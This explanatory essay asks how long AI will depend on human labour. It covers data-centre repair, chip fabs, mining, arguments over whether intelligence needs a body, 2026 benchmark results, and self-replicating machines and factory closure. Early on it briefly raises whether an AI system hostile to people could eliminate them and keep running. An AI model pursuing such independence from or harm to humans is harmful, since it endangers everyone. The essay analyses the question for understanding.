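# Whether advanced AI needs robots, and how fast machines could take over physical work

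## How AI depends on human hands

The artificial intelligence (AI) programs that now answer questions and write computer code run on specialised chips in data centres. These centres draw electricity from power plants, and their hardware comes from a long chain of factories and mines. The AI production stack is everything needed to make and run AI, from the mine to the data centre. People still build, operate and repair this stack, so for now AI cannot do without them.

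In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee differ by decades on how long AI will depend on human hands. Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who has written for years about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Their disagreement bears on how fast an economy could grow once machines did the manual work, and on whether an AI system hostile to people could get rid of them and keep running.

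### One answer, traced back to the mine

When someone types a question into a chatbot, a server in a data centre works out the reply on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. These chips break often. Hoffman and Smith (2026) point out in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that above 10,000 GPUs, a failure rate of 0.01% guarantees problems every day. Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026), in *HardwareDx*, give an average of 15 to 18 minutes to the next failure in clusters of 100,000. When the chips work in step on one job, such as training a new model, a single failed machine can leave thousands of others idle.

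Wen and colleagues describe a repair routine at Google in which software diagnoses faults and technicians fix them by hand. A monitoring system takes a suspect machine offline, and tests run on it for hours. HardwareDx, a diagnostic model, uses the results and a map of how the parts connect to pick the likely faulty part from more than a hundred replaceable units. For a suspected processor fault, the plan is for the technician to pull the part out and push it back in ("reseating"), then replace it if the tests still fail, then replace the whole motherboard. In a live trial, the model cut average repair time by 18.3% on a GPU platform and 16.1% on a platform built on Google's own AI chips, compared with the older rule-based software. (The GPU figure rests on only 225 repair cases and has a wide margin of error.) The repairs were faster because of better decisions about which part the technician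 should work on.

Meta is trying to make its data centers less dependent on human hands. *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists swapping cables and restarting servers among the tasks on trial. According to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*, a pair of two-armed robots has been doing cable work in Iowa under human supervision. The article also reports staff complaints that autonomous robots spend far too long charging.

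The chips also give off heat, which many AI servers remove with water. Lenovo's service manual for one such server restricts removal of the GPU board to trained technicians. The technician needs a special carrier for the water loop and a new set of putty pads, because the old ones can't be reused. A robot doing this job would have to handle the soft pads, the water loop and a very expensive board together.

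AI data centres employ few people, but some of them must be able to keep the power on. Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an analysis that puts the usual staff at 15 to 300. In Thanksgiving week of 2022, a transformer failed a test at a site run by NTT Global Data Centers, and Kurt Bogle, a regional director, had to find a spare and arrange the swap without interrupting service. IT Brew's *Data centers face shortage of professionals with experience*, which recounts the episode, reports that firms now compete for a limited pool of electricians and mechanical technicians. Data centres also depend on the power grid. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that people run the power plants and have to manufacture replacements for the countless parts that can break.

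The same group estimates that GPUs last about five to seven years, so even a data centre that never expands needs replacement chips from a factory, or fab. Fabs are among the most automated workplaces in the AI supply chain. At the Arizona site of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, about 700 sealed pods carry wafers (the thin discs that become chips) along overhead tracks. The site still employs around 3,000 engineers, technicians and support staff, according to Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026).

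Until recently, some of the work in chip factories, or fabs, was plain lifting. TSMC describes employees unpacking, carrying and delivering wafers by hand, and says its automated packing system removes 13 million manual tasks in an average year. It says a separate system for its wafer warehouses cut the weight that staff handle by 95%. Older fabs are harder to convert. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*, a manager at the robot maker Kuka says overhead carriers cannot go into buildings with low ceilings, so wheeled robots would have to do the carrying there.

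Chip factories also rely on engineers to find faults. *Semiconductor Fabs III*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a finished chip whose transistors switch on at the wrong voltage. That points to a problem with the gate oxide, a thin insulating layer, and so to one or two machines. The engineers responsible for those machines then search signals and maintenance records to find out what went wrong. Much of what such engineers know is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. AI Impacts adds that other organisations have found this knowledge difficult to copy.

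The AI supply chain begins with mining. Wafers start as quartz, and data centres also need copper and gallium. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) estimates that data centres could come to account for 2% of world demand for copper and silicon and more than a tenth of demand for gallium, and that China does 80 to 90% of the world's refining of silicon, gallium and rare earths. Large machines do the heavy digging, but people operate them. Neel's *The Planetary Factory* includes equipment operators at large mines among the workers hidden "inside your computer". A map by Globaia marks about 400 sites that the AI supply chain depends on, including Spruce Pine in North Carolina and Kolwezi in the Democratic Republic of Congo. How widely the sites are spread matters as much as how many there are because, as Lee remarks, if a mine in Chile supplies something the AI supply chain needs,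 somebody has to be at that mine to do the work that machines can't.

Cotra guesses that the present AI population needs tens of millions of people, and Lee did not dispute it. She would like somebody to map the AI production stack and count the people in it. The count would depend heavily on where the stack is taken to end and the rest of the economy to begin, which is hard to say because miners and electricians also need food, roads and spare parts.

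### Bodies, survival and speed

Arguments about AI and robots often treat three questions as one: whether intelligence needs a body, whether AI could keep existing without people, and whether AI could change the physical world quickly. These questions can have different answers.

Embodiment means having sensors and actuators through which a system perceives and acts on the physical world. An actuator turns energy into movement, as the motor in a robot's joint does. HardwareDx receives temperatures and fan speeds from the machines it diagnoses, but it has no actuators. It still identifies faulty components with better than 95% precision and finds more than 95% of them. So a system that can't move anything can do skilled diagnostic work, though whether that amounts to intelligence in a fuller sense is a separate question. Without technicians to maintain its hardware, the same system would soon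 stop running permanently.

Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. A company could build such an AGI without building any robots, and it would depend on miners and electricians as much as a chatbot does today. OpenAI's definition, which Cotra quotes, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Read literally, that includes a good deal of roofing and nursing. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about a system but disagree about whether it is AGI, because only one of them counts manual work.

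Cotra uses "self-sufficient AI" to mean AI systems plus the infrastructure to keep running and multiplying if every human died. Such a system could still grow slowly. If robots ran all the mines, fabs and power plants it needed, and the system grew by 1% a year, it would outlast humanity but take about seventy years to double in size.

Physical change can still be fast while AI depends completely on people. Meta is building a data centre in Louisiana, named Hyperion, which is expected to employ 7,500 people during construction and 1,000 permanently, according to Information Age. Fortune (2026) reports that projects on this scale are changing landscapes and straining power grids and water tables. People decided to build these projects to meet demand for AI, but AI could come to make more of such decisions. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how physical production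 might accelerate, predicts a period in which AI systems direct human workers, watching through cameras and microphones and advising each person in real time. Google's technicians already work in a mild version of this, carrying out repairs that a model has chosen.

The humanoid gets the most attention of any robot. It has roughly the body plan of a person, usually with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. Part of its appeal is that engineers designed most existing equipment for human workers, so a machine of the same shape could use it unaltered. But some humanoids at work still depend on teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely, either to do a job or to record training data. A teleoperated humanoid in a fab would move the worker to another room, or perhaps another country, but the fab would need that worker as much as before.

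### Copying software and building machines

Digital copying means putting the same software onto existing computers, which takes almost no time. Forethought notes that a developer can run millions of copies of a powerful system in parallel as soon as it is trained, whereas producing millions of humanoid robots would take years even after somebody perfected one. Self-replication here means the physical counterpart, in which a physical system makes another of its kind.

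Hardware limits how far AI systems can copy themselves. Cotra observes that a population of AI systems could fit more copies onto the same chips for a while by distilling themselves into smaller models or making their code more efficient. After that, each new copy would need a new chip, and making the chip would require every step described above, from the mine onward. The system that would have to replicate is therefore much bigger than a robot. Forethought imagines a set of factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, with no single robot able to reproduce itself. The share of its own needs that such a system supplies is called its closure, which is hard to measure.

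A quantity that grows in this way has a doubling time, the time it takes to double. Start with $N_0$ units and a doubling time of $T$ years, and after $t$ years there are

$$N(t) = N_0 \times 2^{t/T}.$$

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If yearly output doubled every year, it would reach 512,000 in 2030 and about a million in 2031. About half of the increase would come in the final year, so the industry would look small for most of the period.

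The starting figure is uncertain. MERICS, a think tank that studies China, puts the number of humanoids in China alone at 12,800, which it takes to be about 90% of the world total, while *Humanoid Robot Production Surged Tenfold in 2025, But Commercial Deployments Remain Limited* (Wang, 2026) puts the worldwide number at more than 20,000. If the number doubles every year, starting from 20,000 instead of 16,000 gives 1.28 million after six years instead of 1.02 million. The doubling time matters far more. In six years, 16,000 grows to about 65 million if it doubles every six months, but only to 128,000 if it doubles every two years. The arithmetic also doesn't depend on who builds the robots. Human workers in ordinary factories could produce all of the million humanoids in the example without any self-replication.

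### Why some expect a slow arrival and others a fast one

People who doubt that AI will move quickly into physical work point first to machines that worked well but spread slowly. Lee saw sidewalk delivery robots that seemed ready to be everywhere, but six years later they still weren't, although the company had grown much larger. He thinks that today's humanoids fall well short of human hands, and that cost and reliability are also obstacles, since a robot that goes back to the factory every week is of little use. On this view, firms will keep buying simpler machines that are bolted to the floor and hiring people for the last 1% of the job, so people will remain necessary even as robots multiply. MERICS likewise reports that humanoids in Chinese factories are still "only half as efficient as humans", and Wang describes most real-world projects at the end of 2025 as small trials that depended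 mainly on subsidies, strategic investment and supply-chain partnerships. Lee also points to tacit knowledge, suggesting that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs.

People who expect machines to take over physical work quickly think that robots mainly lack good software. Cotra leans towards the view that humanoids are not yet useful more because of poor control software than because of poor bodies, and AI developers are improving software quickly. A better control program could be copied to every suitable robot at once. She expects general-purpose robotics to follow the path of language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time after training on a very broad range of examples. AI systems might acquire tacit knowledge through reading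 and experiment, or by learning on the job. Demand for chips already exceeds what TSMC can supply, so it would be profitable to automate the work of scarce fab workers in this way. Forethought adds that AI could raise output through human workers before any of these robots arrived, and that once robots could do all the work of making robots, each round of building would enlarge the workforce for the next.

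## Whether intelligence needs a body

People who expect AGI to arrive soon think that software will improve first and robots later. According to an old objection, a system can become generally intelligent only by perceiving the physical world and acting in it. If so, good robots must come before AGI, and more chips in data centres won't bring it sooner.

The objection comes from embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on having a body and using it. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), writing about the roboticist Rodney Brooks, puts it as the idea that "true intelligence emerges from interaction with the physical world". As an argument against language models, it goes like this:

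1. Concepts get their meaning from perceiving the world and acting on it.
2. A program that only takes in and puts out text does neither, so its concepts have no meaning.
3. A system whose concepts have no meaning can't become generally intelligent.
4. So a program of this kind can't become generally intelligent.

Even if meaning requires a body, the argument fails unless intelligence also requires meaning. A program might solve every problem people give it even though the words mean nothing to it.

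### Turing's two routes

Alan Turing, who worked out the theory behind the digital computer, considered both routes in "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report that was first published in 1970. Brooks, in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, describes the machine Turing had in mind. Its builders would take a whole man and replace each part with machinery, including television cameras, microphones, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms". A computer of "immense size" would steer it from a distance. Turing called this probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but rejected it as too slow and impractical.

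Turing proposed to see what a "brain" could do more or less without a body, and listed five fields for it: games such as chess, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) reports that he doubted the learning of languages, which he thought depended "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible". So Turing thought a machine with a body was more likely to work, but he never claimed that intelligence was impossible without one. He turned out to be wrong about language, because programs without bodies made their breakthrough there.

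### Where words might get their meaning

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, argued that people grasp a situation as a whole before they take in its details, and that the body makes this possible. Someone who reaches for a glass of water and gets milk is disoriented at first and tastes neither water nor milk. Once they guess that it is milk, the taste makes sense. They guess milk and not petrol because they are at a meal, where they expect certain things. Dreyfus thought a computer had to start from separate facts and test them against explicit rules. He didn't think AI was impossible, but according to a summary of *Mind Over Machine*, he held that a machine with human-like intelligence would need a body and a social upbringing more or less like ours.

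Dreyfus's opponents preferred to attack his remarks about robots. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, made fun of the suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could never move fast enough to play ping-pong, but an arm's speed has little to do with whether thinking needs a body. Dreyfus was mainly attacking programs that followed rules written by people, and he was right that they were bad at recognising complicated patterns. Neural networks, which adjust to fit examples, have since learned to label images and transcribe speech without a body. That suggests the earlier programs failed because of their hand-written rules rather than because they lacked bodies.

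The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the argument about meaning its best-known form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asks how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not just to the people who read its output. He imagines somebody trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads to more symbols that need defining. A code-breaker might manage it by drawing on a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thinks somebody with no first language never could, and he adds in a footnote that all of Chinese literature wouldn't help.

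His solution starts with the senses. A person who sees many horses forms internal copies of what reaches the eye, which are enough to tell one horse from another. To recognise something as a horse, the person must also pick out the features that separate horses from everything else, and the word "horse" attaches to those features. Other words can then be defined using words grounded in this way. If "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded, someone who has never seen a zebra can learn that it is a horse with stripes and recognise one on sight. So a person can learn most words from descriptions, as long as they learn some through perception.

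Brooks went further in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), proposing the "physical grounding hypothesis" that an intelligent system must ground its representations in the physical world through sensors and actuators. "Typed input and output are no longer of interest," he wrote. He argued from evolution that reasoning and language are fairly simple once a creature can move around, sense its surroundings and stay alive. Life took about three billion years to get from single cells to fish and insects, while writing is less than 5,000 years old.

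Brooks also supported his argument with robots. One, called Allen, used sonar to avoid obstacles, wander about and head for distant places. Two toy cars named Tom and Jerry chased moving objects using a program that fitted on a single chip with 256 logic gates. These machines showed that a robot can get around a room with very little reasoning, but none of them did any mathematics or held a conversation, so they couldn't show that reasoning needs a robot. The argument from evolution has a similar gap, because engineers may be able to develop abilities in a different order from the one in which animals acquired them. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks himself wrote that the way human brains are organised is sufficient for intelligence, but that nobody knew whether it was necessary, which could also be said of human bodies.

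### What text and images supply

Language models are a fairly direct test of Harnad's dictionary argument. Early models had a huge amount of text but no first language and no senses. On his account, they should have gone from one word to another without ever reaching what any of them meant, yet they learned to hold conversations and answer questions.

One explanation for why language models perform well is that text carries more information about the world than a dictionary does. Millions of people have written about horses, and their use of the word reflects what horses are like. Another explanation is that the models perform well without meaning anything. The people who wrote the text had seen horses, and the people who read the output give it meaning. The model is then, in Harnad's term, "parasitic" on what is in human heads.

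Harnad could accept the second explanation without giving up his argument. In another footnote he says that grounding is strictly a problem for people who want to model the mind, not for AI in general. If ungrounded symbols produced all the intelligent performance that AI researchers wanted, he writes, there would be "no reason whatsoever" to demand that the symbols have intrinsic meaning. He did suspect that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. But his paper doesn't commit him to a ceiling on what language models can do, though people often cite it as a reason why there must be one.

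The leading systems also no longer get only text. Many learn from pictures too, and training on captioned images comes close to Harnad's own proposal, which was to have a neural network learn which names go with which sensory inputs. Such training leaves out action, which Brooks thought essential but Harnad set aside in a footnote. Current models do act in software, where they can run the code they write and read the error messages. None of this amounts to embodiment, which requires contact with the physical world. But the argument against language models treats perception, action and having a body as inseparable, when a system can have some perception and some action without a body.

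Brooks has since conceded much of the point about language. His September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* calls language models "self-contained language machines", with "none of the long expected grounding" in real-world experience. He says their success astonished most researchers, including him. He sets this beside Turing's remark that a machine meant to find things out for itself should "roam the countryside", which language models had not done.

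Brooks qualifies the concession. He complains that the models still make things up, and he argues that their designers drew on knowledge of the human body. In speech recognition, for example, engineers cut the sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands before feeding it to the network. They use methods that telephone engineers developed by working out what a human listener needs to hear. Brooks thinks that image labelling and language models also relied on engineers imitating parts of human physiology. If he is right, the designers' knowledge of bodies helped, but the finished system still didn't need a body of its own.

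### Mathematics and unfamiliar games in 2026

Whether concepts without grounding can support general intelligence is partly a question about performance, and the evidence on performance has changed quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI stated in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1970s. The conjecture says that in any network of points joined by lines, if no single line holds two parts together, one can choose a set of loops that runs along every line exactly twice. In September, OpenAI reported that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems.

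Both are the developer's statements about its own products. They also concern mathematics, which Turing picked because a machine could work on it without much contact with the outside world, so someone who thinks intelligence needs a body might have expected machines to succeed there first. Still, if the symbols were effectively random to the system, it would be hard to see how it could solve a problem with no published answer.

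ARC-AGI-3 is a better test because it measures how a system copes with a situation it hasn't met before. The ARC Prize Foundation built it from interactive games that are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The player gets no instructions and has to explore each game to work out its rules and goal (Buntz, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, 2026). The score depends on efficiency as well as success. Graders count the actions a system takes to finish each level and compare them with a baseline from human players (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

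The results depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra from September 2026:

| Harness | What the model keeps between steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with long histories condensed | 99.9% |

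Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, since Sol used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol. TNW adds that with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", about 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. OpenAI had found a similar effect with Sol in one game. No leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels once the harness let it keep its earlier reasoning.

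These scores count against the claim that a system without a body can't explore, work out a goal or learn unfamiliar rules. They also suggest that the models had been held back partly by limited memory. Astra and Sol did better when they could retain what they had already worked out, which didn't require a body.

Results from games don't answer every argument for embodiment, though. In 1991 Brooks criticized programs that live in a model world with its own built-in physics, where they have perfect perception and every action works as intended. That fairly describes a computer game, where objects behave consistently and no sensor gets dirty. Brooks also argued that only a system with a body can prove that it copes with the real world. This argument doesn't depend on any claim about meaning, and game scores can't answer it. A more philosophical claim is that a system without a body understands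 nothing, however well it performs. Test scores can't refute that claim, but it gives no reason to expect AGI later, because AGI is a matter of what a system can do.

### What may still be missing

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has a more practical objection. He thinks that learning to predict the next word is the wrong way to learn how the physical world works, because so little of that knowledge is in text. An infant learns that unsupported objects fall long before it can read or talk, and largely by watching. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed systems built around a "world model", which predicts what will happen next and how the system's actions would change it. The system could then plan by trying out actions in the model first. It would predict a summary of the useful information in a video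 rather than every pixel, since details like the exact flutter of each leaf are unpredictable and seldom matter.

LeCun's claim is weaker than the one Brooks made in 1990. A system without a body could learn much of what LeCun wants from video, so his objection is less about bodies than about what AI developers train their systems to predict. ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence on this objection. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact world models, writing their mechanics as logical rules in a shorthand it had invented. So a model of this kind can build a world model when the world runs on exact rules. The behavior of wet cloth or a half-stripped screw is harder to write as logical rules, and whether LeCun's objection holds for such things is still unresolved.

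The claim that physical skill is a separate ability, which text doesn't supply, also survives. A system could read every manual on replacing a GPU board without learning how hard to press. Brooks's evolutionary argument holds up better here than it did for reasoning. If evolution spent most of its time on sensing and moving, those may well be the hard parts to engineer. Roboticists know a version of this as Moravec's paradox. In the 2025 essay, Brooks points out that human hands are full of sensors, and that robots learning from video get no data on touch or force.

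An AGI would need a body to do manual work. But the results of 2026 give little reason to think that robots have to come before an AGI that can do cognitive work.

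## What counts as a self-replicating machine

To do without people, an AGI would need machines that could make chips, power plants and more machines. Engineers have announced self-copying machines several times since the 1950s, but some started with raw plastic and others with nearly finished parts.

Self-replication is a matter of degree, and judging a particular machine requires knowing what it started with. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, describes about the easiest case imaginable. Identical industrial robots stand in a row, complete except that all but one of them lack a fuse. The robot with a fuse takes another fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts to work. The first robot has in some sense reproduced, although whoever built the row did nearly all the work. At the other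 extreme would be a machine that could copy itself out of a hot gas of mixed elements. People fall in between. The NASA team estimated that specifying a human body atom by atom would take about $10^{28}$ bits, while the chromosomes hold about $10^{10}$, and the environment supplies the rest.

### Von Neumann's scheme

In 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann lectured on whether a machine could build another as complicated as itself. His answer was published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Living things reproduce without becoming simpler, but biologists in 1949 couldn't explain how, and there seemed to be a good argument that machines couldn't do the same. A machine that makes something has to contain a full description of the product, plus the means of following it, so it ought to be more complicated than what it makes. Each generation would then be simpler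 than the last.

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a large container among an endless supply of simple parts, such as girders, "muscles" that contract, and devices that weld or cut. It has three units and an instruction tape:

- The constructor, $A$, follows a description of any machine and builds that machine from the parts.
- The copier, $B$, duplicates a description without following it.
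- The controller, $C$, switches $A$ and $B$ on at the right times.
- The tape holds the description, written $\phi(X)$ for a machine $X$.

Suppose the tape describes the machine's own three units, $A+B+C$. Replication then goes like this:

1. $C$ switches on $B$, which copies the tape until there are three of them.
2. $C$ switches on $A$, which follows one tape to build a new $A+B+C$ and uses the tape up in the process.
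3. $C$ attaches another tape to the new machine and cuts it loose. The parent keeps the last one.

In symbols,

$$(A+B+C)+\phi(A+B+C)\;\longrightarrow\;2\,\big[(A+B+C)+\phi(A+B+C)\big].$$

(Von Neumann's own version made only two tapes, which left the parent without one. His editor points out that an extra copy fixes this.)

The machine has to both follow the instructions on its tape and copy the tape. If it only followed them, its offspring would be complete except for the instructions and could not reproduce. Copying alone would produce only more tapes. Putting a description of the tape on the tape would not remove the need for copying, because that description would need describing too, and so on for ever. The copier avoids this by duplicating the tape mark by mark, whatever the marks mean, so the tape has to describe only the machine.

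Von Neumann objected to having a machine copy itself by inspection instead of from a tape. Examining a working machine means prodding its parts, which could set off other parts and change the original during copying, whereas reading a tape leaves it unchanged. He also suspected that any general method of copying without a description would run into a logical paradox. But a stored description may be only the simplest method. Freitas and Zachary (1981) mention designs by the researcher Laing in which a machine has two parts, and each inspects and rebuilds the other.

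Cells turned out to work much as von Neumann had proposed. A cell follows its DNA when it makes proteins and copies that DNA when it divides, using different molecular machinery for each. In an interview for Web of Stories, the biologist Sydney Brenner goes through von Neumann's units one by one and connects the scheme with the history of DNA.

Von Neumann then added a fourth unit, $D$, which can be any machine. If the tape describes $A+B+C+D$, each round produces a $D$ as well as a new replicator. Later generations inherit random changes to the part of the tape that describes $D$, while a change to the part for $A$, $B$ or $C$ usually leaves the offspring sterile. This interested him most. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* notes that he thought replication alone was trivial, since crystals do it, and was looking for the least complexity that would allow evolution. An industry doesn't need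 random mutation, but it does need $D$, because a machine that could only copy itself couldn't supply an AI system with chips.

The scheme shows that self-replication is logically possible, but it shows much less about the engineering. Von Neumann admitted that by taking the parts as given he had left out half the problem, perhaps "the more important half". His machine finds its girders and muscles floating nearby, while a factory has to make or obtain its parts.

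### Closure and the last few per cent

Freitas and Gilbreath divide closure, the share of its needs that a system supplies itself, into three kinds:

- **Matter:** the system can obtain every material it needs and turn it into every part.
- **Energy:** it can generate enough power, in a usable form, to run all this.
- **Information:** it can direct and control every step.

A system with full closure can still take in sunlight and ore, as long as it collects and processes them without outside help. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) treats closure as a comparison between a list of everything the factory can make and a list of everything it consists of and needs. If anything on the second list is missing from the first, the factory can't fully replicate on its own.

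Filling a gap can open new ones. Suppose a factory can't make ball bearings, so its designers add a machine for grinding them. That machine contains a grinding wheel and a motor, which the factory must now be able to make as well. If each part on the list calls for $r$ new kinds of part on average, a factory that starts with $n$ kinds ends up needing

$$n(1+r+r^2+\dots)=\frac{n}{1-r}$$

as long as $r$ is less than 1. With 1,000 kinds of part and $r=0.5$, the list stops at 2,000. With $r=0.9$ it stops at 10,000, and with $r$ at 1 or above it never stops.

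A self-replicating factory with 95% closure can grow much more slowly than one with 100%, because its growth depends on the supply of imports. Suppose a 100-tonne factory takes a year to build a copy of itself, making 95 tonnes of the copy and importing the other 5. If imports are unlimited, the number of factories doubles every year. But if suppliers can deliver only 50 tonnes a year in total, the factories can complete at most ten copies a year, however many factories there are.

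| End of year | Factories with unlimited imports | Factories with 50 tonnes of imports a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 26 |
| 6 | 64 | 36 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 76 |

For the first four years nobody could tell the two cases apart. After that, growth with limited imports is linear, at ten factories a year. In general, a factory of mass $M$ with closure $c$, sharing a fixed supply of imports $I$ a year, can produce at most

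$$\frac{I}{(1-c)M}$$

copies a year. Raising closure from 95% to 99% cuts the imports to 1 tonne a copy and lifts the ceiling to 50 copies a year. That sounds like a big improvement, but a population that doubles every year reaches the new ceiling only two years later than the old one.

Repairs can stop growth altogether. If every existing factory also needed a tonne of imported spares each year, 50 factories would use up the whole supply just to stay in working order. This limit disappears if the suppliers expand as fast as the factories do. But the suppliers are then part of the growing system, which can grow no faster than they can.

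Labour can limit growth the same way. A factory might make all of its own mass and still need 20 newly trained technicians for each copy. If 1,000 technicians qualify each year, no more than 50 new factories can open each year. So a robot industry that depended on people for one small but necessary job could grow very fast for a while and then stop accelerating, unless it automated that job too.

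A percentage by mass also doesn't show how hard the remainder is to make. Freitas and Gilbreath report that engineers call the imported remainder "vitamin parts", and give microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. These weigh almost nothing compared with girders but are much harder to make. If robots made its concrete, steel and copper, an AI data centre could probably reach a high closure by mass, but it would still depend on TSMC for its chips.

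### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA team tried to design a factory that would make all of its own parts. A "seed" of 100 tonnes would land on the Moon and expand over a year into a disc 120 metres across, under a canopy of solar cells. Robots would melt the soil into paving slabs and dig a ring-shaped mine around the edge. Inside, a chemical section would extract the elements, a fabrication section would cast parts and trim them with lasers, and an assembly section would put the machines together. After that, the seed would make 100 tonnes of its own components each year, enough for one copy.

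The team assumed the one-year replication time, though people often cite it as a result of the study. They also chose the factory's mass of 100 tonnes in advance, partly because it was roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried. They then estimated that a factory would need 63 to 146 tonnes of machinery and 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts of power to produce 100 tonnes of its own parts in a year. The assumed mass and time are therefore consistent with each other, but the calculation doesn't show that a real factory would achieve either. The team called the component figures "only crude estimates".

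The study's closure figure of 90 to 96% is similarly easy to misread. It came from earlier work on manufacturing in space, and the systems in that work weren't meant to replicate. The team's own calculation covered raw materials only, and asked how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. For a single element the answer is

$$R=\frac{O}{E\times I},$$

where $O$ is the element's share of the product, $I$ is its share of the soil, and $E$ is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team put at 0.93. Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil, so a product that is one-tenth aluminium needs about 1.6 kg of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million. A product containing just 1% copper would need nearly 750 kg.

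A factory that used 84 elements, in the proportions of American industry in the 1970s, would have to process 2,984 kg of soil for each kilogram of itself. The team's own design used 18 elements and would need 45 kg. In every case they examined, the first 90% of closure took no more than 14 kg, so most of the soil was needed for the last 10%. Designers can therefore raise closure a lot by avoiding rare materials, for example by using aluminium wire instead of copper.

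Electronics are harder to design around. The team set aside about three tonnes for equipment to make them. ASML, the Dutch firm that builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, says its latest model weighs about 150 tonnes, 1.5 times as much as the entire seed. A lunar factory could use much cruder chips, but frontier AI as developers now build it couldn't. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later paper on lunar replicators, still treats closure of nearly 100% as the most critical issue.

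Supplying the factory's information looks easier now than it did in 1980. The team estimated that its full instructions would come to no more than $10^{12}$ bits, or 125 gigabytes, which now fits on a memory stick. People might not be able to write them all down, though, because so much of what factory engineers know is tacit. Freitas and Merkle point out that the factory didn't have to control itself, since operators on Earth could have run it remotely, or people could have lived in it and helped it to reproduce. A sufficiently capable AI could take over from those operators and supply most of the missing information, but the factory would still have to make physical parts such as its own bearings.

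### Machines that have copied themselves

The NASA team proposed four steps for getting from theory to a working factory. First, a robot would build a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to do the same, which the team called the "Fertility Test". Second, the robot would also build other useful things from parts. Third, it would work from only metal bars, ingots and sheets. Fourth, it would work from only ore and soil. Nobody has built a machine that completes all four steps, but several have done something like the first.

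Some of the earliest self-replicating machines were very simple. In the late 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose made wooden blocks that slid about in a tray when he shook it. They hooked together in pairs only if the tray already held a hooked pair, and each new pair had the same arrangement as the original. The pair copied itself, but Penrose made the blocks and supplied the energy by shaking the tray.

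*Self-Reproducing Machines* (Zykov and colleagues, 2005) describes a robot built from motorised cubes about 10 cm wide. Each cube could swivel and grip its neighbours with magnets. A tower of four cubes bent over, picked up new cubes that people supplied at fixed points, and stacked them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. The new tower helped with its own assembly. Each cube came with its own motor, computer and program, so the robot only had to arrange them. The robot physically assembled a copy of itself, but it fell well short of von Neumann's scheme.

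*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder and colleagues, 2025) goes a little further with repair and growth. Its robots are made of bars that can lengthen, shorten and join at the ends by magnets. The bars formed flat shapes and then three-dimensional ones, and a robot could add spare bars to become larger or more capable. One pyramid-shaped robot picked up an extra bar, used it like a walking stick, and moved downhill about two-thirds faster. Such a robot could also replace a broken limb from a pile of spares, which would be useful where no people are available to repair it. But the robots couldn't make new bars, so the laboratory had to supply them.

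*Kinematic Self-Replication in Reconfigurable Organisms* (Kriegman et al., 2021) describes "xenobots", swimming clusters of about 3,000 frog cells. When placed in a dish of loose frog cells, the xenobots swept them into piles, and the larger piles developed into new swimming clusters. Round xenobots produced at most two generations. A computer search found that a C shape swept up cells better, which raised the maximum to four. The parents contributed only movement. Each loose cell already had its own DNA and could grow, so xenobots are closer to the fuse-inserting robot than headlines about living, self-replicating robots suggested.

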